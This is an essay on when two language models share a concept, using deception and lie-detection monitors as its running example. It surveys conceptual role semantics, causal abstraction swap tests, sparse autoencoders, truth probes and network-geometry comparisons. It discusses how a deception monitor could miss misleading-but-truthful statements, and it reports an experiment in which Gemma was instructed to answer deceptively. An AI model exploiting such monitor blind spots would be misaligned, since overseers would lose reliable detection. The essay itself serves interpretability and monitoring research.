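Suppose researchers test two language models, A and B, on ten inferences about lying, and the models agree on nine. From "Sam lied to Ana", both infer that Sam told Ana something, that Sam wanted Ana to believe something Sam took to be false, and that Ana has a reason to trust Sam less. Both deny that actors are lying when they speak their lines. The tenth inference is about the seller in the shop example, who hides a heater's fault by truthfully saying that it passed its factory tests. B infers that the seller lied, and A doesn't.

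The nine inferences can't include the one from "Sam lied" to "Sam believed that the statement was false", because B can't consistently accept it while calling the truthful seller a liar. So one difference has already led to another, much as described in step 6.

A strict holist concludes that A and B have different concepts of lying, and also different concepts of trust, sellers and heaters. But the holist would conclude the same if the models disagreed only about the price of the heater, so this conclusion doesn't help predict whether a lie detector built for A will work on B.

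### Counting only some inferences

Philosophers who reject step 2 hold that only a few inferences make a concept what it is. For "bachelor", these include the inference to "unmarried" but not the one to "dislikes commitment". On this view, called molecularism, whether the two models share the concept of lying depends on which inferences about lying are among the few. If they include the inference that liars believe their statements to be false, B doesn't have the concept, and its word "lie" means something more like "mislead". If they are all among the nine inferences that the models share, A and B have the same concept, and one of them is wrong about truthful sellers. Researchers should relabel whatever they have found in B in the first case, but could try to correct B's mistake in the second.

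W. V. Quine's challenge is to say which inferences determine a concept. They seem to be those that hold in virtue of meaning alone, but Quine argued that nobody can explain this idea without going in a circle. Experience tests our beliefs in groups, and when a prediction fails, we could in principle give up any belief in the group.

Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, replies that step 3 still doesn't follow. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but that doesn't make everyone bald. Block thinks Quine's challenge is a problem for both sides. If an inference can fix meaning only by being true in virtue of meaning, and no inference is, then no inference fixes meaning. In that case the holist, who says that all inferences do, is as wrong as the molecularist.

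Peacocke's possession conditions are one way to choose the special inferences. To apply them to B, we would ask whether its verdict on the seller is primitive, meaning that B doesn't treat the verdict's correctness as depending on anything else. If B drops the verdict after reading a dictionary definition of "lie", the verdict wasn't primitive, and A and B may have shared the concept all along. Paul Horwich suggests choosing the basic rules that explain the rest of a thinker's use of a word. This suits networks rather well, because researchers can intervene on a mechanism and see which inferences fail along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have become more hopeful about answering Quine, but no answer has general support.

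### Similarity in place of identity

The other main reply is to accept that no two thinkers have quite the same concepts but hold that similar ones are good enough. If each inference counts equally, A's and B's concepts of lying are nine-tenths alike. Harman and Block have both defended this kind of graded standard, although Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are.

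Even counting the nine shared inferences is difficult. We said that both models infer from "Sam lied to Ana" that Ana has a reason to trust Sam less. But this is the same inference in both only if the models mean the same by "trust", which a holist denies. Two-factor theorists can count two inferences as the same when their parts refer to the same things. They would say that the two concepts of lying differ slightly in role but may still have the same reference. If both models learned "lie" from human writing, and human usage settles what the word refers to, then both refer to lying and the two models really do disagree about the seller. However, similarity of role now depends on a prior account of sameness of reference.

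David Lewis proposed that a concept need only fit most of the role that defines it. If the role consists of ten inferences and a concept must support at least six, 386 combinations qualify. By this standard, A and B easily share the concept of lying. Block warns that a looser definition may fit more than one thing, as it does here. A presumably also has a concept of misleading someone by what one says, which could easily support all ten of B's inferences about lying, so a simple count would make A's *mislead* the best match for B's *lie*.

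A score of nine-tenths also doesn't show which inference differs. If the shop's assistant sells faulty heaters by telling misleading truths, only the tenth inference matters, and a monitor built on A's concept of lying would miss every case.

Akeel Bilgrami's reply to the holism objection does better on this point. He holds that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation fix what a word means in it. People offering each other sugar for their coffee need to agree that it is sweet, but not on where it comes from. On this view, A and B share a concept of lying when the subject is flat denials, but not when it is factory tests. But whenever two thinkers disagree, the belief they disagree about is relevant, so they again seem to mean different things. Bilgrami avoids this by leaving the disputed belief out of the shared meaning, but that belief may be what explains each thinker's actions.

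### Nearest neighbours

Language models provide a way to measure the similarity that the similarity reply relies on. They learn from which words appear together, and they place words with similar uses close together in activation space. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that this makes the models holistic, because a word's place depends on its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends the same reading of today's models. Grindrod describes the view of meaning that seems to underlie the technology, and doesn't claim that it must be true of human language.

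By their standard, two spaces agree on a word to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, regardless of its coordinates. This makes it possible to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, a difference that Fodor and Lepore had raised as a separate objection.

Grindrod and colleagues tested how stable neighbours are by adding text to small models. They counted which words occur near each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long, and then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. Every similarity score they report for "know" changed a little, but its nearest neighbours ("understand", "it", "see", "think" and so on) stayed in the same order. Stein uses "glass" only twice, while Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. The closest neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms"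 and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

They then trained a neural network on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and another on the same text plus 21 million words of philosophy. "Can" kept all of its ten nearest neighbours, though two swapped places. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the philosophy, kept seven. So new text affects some words more than others, and has little effect on a word that is used often and consistently. This is a good answer to the fear that any change would make every concept unrecognisable. But the models were tiny by current standards, and training was partly random, so some of the changes may be noise.

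Having the same neighbours is a much weaker condition than having the same role in inference. In both networks, the second-nearest neighbour of "can" is "must", and confusing the two would invalidate many inferences. Models A and B might well have identical neighbours for "lie", such as "fib" and "deceive". Comparing neighbours would then show that they agree on the word and would miss the disputed tenth inference.

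Grindrod and colleagues also consider how similar two meanings must be for people to understand each other. One suggestion is that understanding comes in degrees and we only speak of failure when we notice it. For example, a guest says yes to peas and finds out at dinner that the cook meant marrowfat peas. The suggestion seems right for this case, but a monitor whose concept of lying is slightly off may fail without anyone noticing, and a safety team most needs to find those failures.

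### Features as building blocks

Sparse autoencoders seem to support a rival to holism, because they represent a model's activations as sums of features, many of which people can interpret. Perhaps a model represents "king" by combining *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and the word's nearness to "queen" is only a by-product. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. Grindrod calls this the "feature composition view". If it were correct, two models could share a concept by building it from the same features, whatever their other differences.

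Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that the autoencoder's success in reconstructing activations from features doesn't prove the view correct. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and we could rebuild many words from a common stock of them. The columns would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings.

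This is better evidence that the features are interpretable, but few of them look like basic meanings. Grindrod examined the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, a deliberately easy case in which only four features of a small autoencoder contributed noticeably. They were for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The feature for "grow" supplied almost all of the meaning. A random sample of features from Google's Gemma 2 2B model included one for roofs and another for air conditioning systems. Bigger autoencoders tend to find even more specific features, because one feature for blue squares keeps fewer units active than separate features for *blue* and *square*.

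Grindrod concludes that features are on a par with words, as further items in the same network of similarities, each with its own neighbours. This works only if features are separate, countable items. They wouldn't be if every direction in activation space were a feature, because between any two directions there is always a third. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, but this is an appeal to intuition. A more practical worry is that when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same model, a feature may acquire many new and very specific neighbours. Its list of nearest neighbours would then change although the model hadn't.

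### One concept, several mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when having a feature amounts to understanding a concept. They look for four things, and use the Golden Gate Bridge feature as their main example:

- The feature unites different presentations of one thing, such as text and photographs.
- It is specific, so that it reaches its highest activity only for this bridge and not for any famous landmark.
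- The model uses it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge.
- The model can misapply it, which requires a standard of correctness, such as a function acquired in training.

Only the third condition is about role, and it requires the feature to affect behaviour but doesn't specify how. Beckmann and Queloz add that understanding a concept involves mastering its connections to others, as *bachelor* is connected to *unmarried*. They locate many of these connections in the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a network that process each token separately. When a feature for cats is active, the perceptrons can activate features for mammals and fur.

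Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such conceptual connections from factual ones, like the one between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, but admit that the line may not be sharp. In their account, the same parts of the network supply both kinds in much the same way. A molecularist therefore couldn't use the wiring they describe to identify which connections belong to the concept, so Quine's challenge applies to networks too.

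They also report that language models usually do a task in several ways at once. When a version of Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another responds to the name and promotes basketball in particular. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that follows logical form, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are can outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits. Peacocke's conditions require a thinker to find a step compelling because of its form. The circuit may meet a requirement like that even though the model as a whole doesn't.

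Proponents of conceptual role semantics tend to assume that each concept has one role, which may be false of these models. One mechanism in B might retrieve the dictionary definition of a lie while another responds to how badly the seller behaved. B could then call the truthful seller a liar when discussing a story but deny it in a vocabulary quiz, so whether B makes the tenth inference would depend on the context. Two models could also agree on all ten inferences through quite different mechanisms and disagree on the eleventh. Researchers can't detect these differences in mechanism from the models' answers alone, so to compare roles inside the networks they have to interfere with the mechanisms and see which answers change.

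## Same causal role in the network: tests by intervention

Before researchers compare the roles of two internal states, they need some reason to think that each state represents anything. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), gives three criteria. A pattern of activity represents a property in a given task if:

- it carries information about the property;
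- the network uses that information to do the task;
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

In the shop example, a successful probe is evidence only that the state carries information about deception. To show that the assistant uses that information, researchers would have to change the state and see the assistant's replies change in a way that fits the label "deception". The state could misrepresent deception if it could become active in an honest conversation and make the assistant behave as though it had something to hide.

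Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees about information and use but objects to tying representation to a task. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. Saying only that they have a map for that one walk would lose most of the explanation. Likewise, if representations were tied to tasks, a finding about deception in short stories would leave open whether the model has the same representation in the shop.

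Yetman therefore ties representation to a range of behaviour. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and doesn't claim they are necessary.

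The conditions don't mention misrepresentation, because Yetman thinks that success and failure depend too much on how a system uses its representations. A driver who stays on the highways can get by with a map that is wrong about all the other streets, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. These cases are a good objection to the idea that misrepresentation always explains failure. But the driver's map still misrepresents the side streets, and Harding requires only that error be possible. Safety researchers have reason to keep Harding's criterion, since they need to be able to say that some of a monitor's alarms are false.

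### The swap test

A theory called causal abstraction makes "use" more precise. It treats both a network and an algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing each variable from others. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables in such a way that interventions on the two have matching results. In symbols,

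$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the variables in the algorithm $A$, and $\omega$ translates $i$ into an intervention on $A$. We should get the same values whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

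Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that receives three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. Suppose we think that it adds $a$ and $b$ first, stores the result at some site inside the network, and adds $c$ later. We can test this by swapping the state of the site:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
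2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and copy the state of the site.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the site with the copied state.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is $(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$.

The technical name for this swap is an interchange intervention. If the network outputs 12, the site has passed one test, but other hypotheses predict 12 as well. Every digit of the source is three higher than the matching digit of the base, so importing any two of them raises the sum by six. A less regular source, such as (4, 7, 9), separates the hypotheses:

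| What the site contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 11 |
| $c$ | 9 | 12 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 17 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the proportion on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\big]$$

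$D$ is the set of pairs of a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$. $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on $x$ when site $L$ is set to its state on $x'$, and $A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's output on $x$ when its variable $S$, here $a + b$, is set to its value on $x'$. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this score to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

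Unlike a probe, the test doesn't pick up information that the network never uses, because swapping $c$ at the site doesn't change the output if the later parts of the network ignore it. Geiger and Lu's team also applied the test to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentence pairs contained nested quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent right and partly matched an algorithm that works out the relations between corresponding phrases and combines them. An older type of network got 46 per cent right and showed no such structure.

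Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a site holds the sum $a + b$, because a site that stores $a$ and $b$ side by side would also pass the test. Copying its state brings over both the 4 and the 5, and the network can add them later. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found an extreme case. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and searched each of its twelve layers for the total. The total scored perfectly at every layer. Yet up to layer 4 they could also find each of the three numbers separately, so the model evidently hadn't added them yet. By layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers fitted better than the hypotheses about other partial sums, but only on some inputs. Pîslar and colleagues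 suggest that the model is in different computational states for different inputs, and propose describing it with a combination of algorithms.

An imperfect score also brings back the disjunction problem. If sarcasm activates the assistant's supposed variable for deception, an algorithm with a variable for deception-or-sarcasm will match the assistant better than one with a variable for deception. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss this problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using a network that is supposed to detect sameness. They suggest that we might prefer the less accurate algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. So causal role allows for error only when combined with something else, such as a theory of functions.

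The most useful swap for testing sameness is between contexts. Researchers could copy the "deception" state from a story about a liar into the conversation about the heater. If the assistant then behaved as it does when it is deceiving a customer, that would be evidence that the state has the same role in both. However, researchers have to specify in advance what the swap should do, which is easy for the arithmetic but harder for deception, because there is no agreed algorithm for deceiving a customer.

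### Translation maps

In the arithmetic example, the site could be a group of neurons that does nothing else, but trained networks rarely have such dedicated groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that learned to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, researchers failed to find groups of neurons for these two intermediate results. But when they rotated the activation space, which amounts to choosing new axes for it, they found the results along the new axes.

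A swap in the rotated space changes only the part of the state that lies along the chosen directions. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the new state is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Distributed alignment search finds $R$ automatically. It starts with an arbitrary $R$ and adjusts it to bring the network's outputs after swaps closer to the algorithm's predictions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this method to the language model Llama to support the claim that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

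Here $R$ defines the translation map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. We could transform the activation space in complicated, nonlinear ways before looking for the algorithm's variables, as long as the transformation was invertible.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any such map, the test becomes trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

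1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. The network never gives two different inputs the same state at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough room to fit in the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers to the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps between states that real inputs can produce. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for standard language models before training. They think the third holds in practice, though it can fail in theory.

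An example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose a network adds $b$ and $c$ first, and we want to show that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. No two inputs share a state, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover all three digits from the state at a site and compute $a + b$ itself. When a swap calls for a new value of $a + b$, the map can supply a state that produces the required output, because the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The network therefore passes every test for adding $a$ and $b$ first, even though the map computes that sum.

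In a similar debate in philosophy, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever we can map its states onto the program's, then running a program is trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect causes and effects, including what would have happened in other circumstances. But the maps in the theorem do respect the effects of interventions, and the result is still trivial.

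Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps for language models from the Pythia family. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks a name accordingly. With a complicated map, the swap test gave nearly perfect scores even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but its swap-test score was nearly perfect from the start.

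A safety team using maps like these could "find" a procedure for deceiving customers even in an untrained assistant.

### What linear maps buy

Most researchers restrict themselves to linear maps such as rotations. A rotation lets them choose which directions to swap, but it can't do much computation itself. In the Pythia experiment, the scores with linear maps rose along with the model's real performance and were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Researchers can also use linear maps, like linear probes, to find information in a usable format.

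A linear test assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores a variable in some other way, the test will miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the variable isn't there. Some small networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols do store information non-linearly. They use a direction for each symbol and the distance along it for the symbol's position in the sequence, so several copies of one symbol lie along a single line at different scales. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, but most searches have used linear tools, so this isn't evidence that models always use linear forms.

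Requiring the map to be linear doesn't completely prevent it from doing the computation in place of the network, either. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got a higher score with a linear map than the network's own accuracy on the task. They are tempted to trust the linear results more, but say they can't formally justify doing so. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the network stores the variables linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They note that researchers had the same argument about how complicated a probe should be, and never settled it.

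Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by accepting that, in a minimal sense, networks run all these algorithms. If we only want to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, even a strange map is enough. But we nearly always want to predict what the network will do on new inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we think she does it by checking each pair for sameness. We should then expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, if she can tell up from down. If she can't manage them, her internal state represented at most the sameness of shapes and faces. A good translation map should likewise work on inputs that weren't used to construct it.

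This gives researchers a better reason to reject the complicated maps than a preference for linear ones. When Sutter and colleagues learned their map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. In other experiments, the test inputs were more like the training inputs, and the complicated maps passed. So the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in the ways that matter for the claim. If a team says the assistant has one representation of deception for heaters and for loans, it should learn the map from conversations about heaters and test it on conversations about loans.

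### Several explanations of one small network

Even without complicated maps, one network can match several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to count the explanations that fitted it.

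They counted in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and used the swap test to look for them in the network. Both passed with perfect scores, and there were 159 different ways to place them in the network.

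The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one placement, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to do several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it significantly further.

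Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations that make the same predictions in different terms, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Similarly, if two explanations of the assistant predict the same behavior in every case, a monitor can rely on either. But explanations that match on all the tested inputs may give different predictions for a new one, and then it matters which is right. Having several equally good explanations also makes claims of sameness harder to interpret, because one team could find that two models share an algorithm while another, using different explanations of the same models, finds that they don't.

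These networks are tiny. A language model has to do a huge number of tasks with the same neurons, and that constraint may rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think that somebody should demonstrate it. They did find 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

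Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compare the information a model contains with the information it uses. They study a model of more realistic size, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". A direction that other researchers had developed as a truth probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

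The team used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice. The first ranking was by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and the second was by how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance alone would have produced just two or three. The overlap was similar for shorter lists, at around 12 per cent.

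The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features from both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 per cent for random ones. The figure of 27 per cent came from removing 54 shared features. With 16 features in each group, the differences were smaller:

| What the team removed | Answers that flipped |
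|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |
| 16 features chosen for matching the probe and being active | 18% |
| 16 features on both lists | 12% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6% |
| 16 features to which the output seemed most sensitive | 5% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips weren't a sign that it had broken down. Removing the probe-only features had a large effect on the probe's reading, nearly five times that of removing the shared ones. In Harding's terms, the probe-only features carry information that the model makes little use of in this task.

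Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18 per cent of answers, so the direction does affect the model's answers. But the model doesn't necessarily use the features that point the same way as the probe, because a feature can point that way and hardly ever be active. This explains why the team did much better when it also took activity into account.

The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features carry evidence of truth, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could change from "True" to "False" than the other way. Features that simply favour the word "True" might have a similar effect. Removing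 a feature can show that it matters, but showing what it contributes takes something more like the swap test.

The experiment covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, and another autoencoder might divide the same activations into different features. It also provides little evidence about deception, because the model got 40 per cent of the statements right, when following the instruction perfectly would have meant getting them all wrong.

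### Whether two networks run the same algorithm

Two networks can agree on every answer and still work differently inside. The best-known example comes from networks that learned to add the way hours on a clock do, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually learned to arrange the numbers around a circle, but the researchers thought the networks used the circle in two different ways.

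In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, the same angle as one o'clock. In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For every pair of hours that adds up to 1 on a 12-hour clock face, this point lies on the line through the hour hand's positions at 12:30 and 6:30. Other sums have other lines, which divide the face into slices. The network can therefore find the answer from the slice that contains the halfway point.

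The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the face, as 1 and 7 are, the point halfway between them is at the centre, where all the slices meet. This shows up in the strength of the network's preference for each possible answer $c$. With $w$ setting the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the two algorithms give

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a - b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

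The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the correct answer only 33 per cent of the time, but three circles together gave it 91 per cent of the time.

Zhong and colleagues devised a 0-to-1 measure of how little a network's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. Their typical Pizza network scored 0.17, and their typical Clock network scored 0.85. They also found that Pizza networks, unlike Clock networks, respond in nearly the same way to small changes in either number. Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one algorithm to the other. The case became a standard example of why the same behaviour doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

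More recent work disputes this case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. On this account, the networks differ in their details but share an abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further. They examined whole groups of neurons in the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the activations just after the two numbers are combined formed the same flat disc, the shape that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They also prove that the Clock's arrangement can't arise under certain conditions, and report that trained networks meet these conditions almost every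 time.

So the networks that made the Clock algorithm well known may have been using the Pizza algorithm all along. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain, and whether they amount to a difference of algorithm depends on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm. Conceptual role semantics had the same difficulty, because the more inferences we count as part of a concept, the fewer thinkers share it.

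Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as the same, at a chosen level of detail, if every network that runs one also runs the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then compare the variants with both original networks. If the networks run different algorithms, a variant should nearly always resemble its own original more than the other network, which gives a score close to 0. If they run the same algorithm, a variant should be about equally likely to resemble either, which gives a score close to 1.

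Sun and Toneva started with a task for which they knew the answer. They built six networks by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list first, in different ways, and two count to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each network, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Variants of the same solution scored high against each other. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. The test therefore gives intermediate scores to broadly similar solutions, which fits the idea that sameness of role comes in degrees.

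Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of working out who received the mango. Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models they studied use one circuit for this and Pythia models use another. The new scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a much larger one that runs the same algorithm.

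But models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make them resemble each other for reasons unrelated to this task. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. Their test uses interventions only to make the variants. They judge resemblance by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's, which is a comparison of geometry.

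## Same geometry: the dispute that produced the first measurements

Comparisons of geometry like Sun and Toneva's grew out of a 1990s argument among philosophers of mind about networks that were tiny compared with today's language models.

### Concepts as positions

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that closeness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. On this view, known as state-space semantics, a concept is a position in the space, so the shop assistant's state for deception should be close to its state for concealment and far from its state for thermostats.

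Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes one of Churchland's examples, a network that learned to recognise faces from 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without a face. It named the same people correctly in new photographs 98 per cent of the time. In its middle layer, faces produced activations in one region and other scenes produced activations in another. The face region was divided into male and female parts. Churchland took the average position of each group as its prototype, or most typical member. A point halfway between the male and female prototypes represented a face of ambiguous gender.

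Some evidence supports this view. People largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others. If concepts are positions, the distances between them can explain all three findings.

### The same-space challenge

Churchland's early accounts treated each axis of the space as a property. One axis of a space for faces might be the width of the nose, and Churchland thought that a realistic space would have at least twenty such axes. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who also pressed the holism objection, replied in 1992 that this only moves the problem. Their argument has roughly these steps:

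1. Two people's concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
3. The dimensions have to be dimensions of meaning, such as width of nose, because positions along them are supposed to give concepts their content.
4. So before we can compare two people's concepts, we need to know whether a dimension in one person's space means the same as a dimension in the other's.
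5. But we wanted the theory to explain what it is for two representations to mean the same.

They called this "the old semantic identity problem back again". If one neural network has three units in its middle layer and another has ten, their activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Even if both have three, the first unit in each may have learned to respond to unrelated things.

Closeness in the space also depends on which dimensions are chosen. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that if we replaced the width of a face's nose with the weight of its owner, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike. They also ask what gives the dimensions their content. If it is a position in some further space, the dimensions of that space need content too, and so on without end. If the dimension for redness means *red* because red things cause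 activity along it, then it is unclear why the concept *dog* can't get its meaning from dogs in the same way, without any space.

### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we don't need to match the dimensions. If closeness captures meaning, we only need to know whether the distances between points in one space match the distances between the corresponding points in the other.

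Their method starts with a set of $m$ stimuli, such as colour samples, that both networks receive. Let $x_i$ be the activation that stimulus $i$ produces in the first network and $y_i$ the activation it produces in the second. The researchers calculate the distance between every pair of activations in each network, which gives two lists of $m(m-1)/2$ numbers, and then the correlation between the lists:

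$$\text{similarity} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

Suppose the pairwise distances between a red, a purple and a green sample are 2, 4 and 5 in a network with three middle units, and 4, 8 and 10 in a network with ten. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the spaces have different numbers of dimensions and nobody has said what any dimension means.

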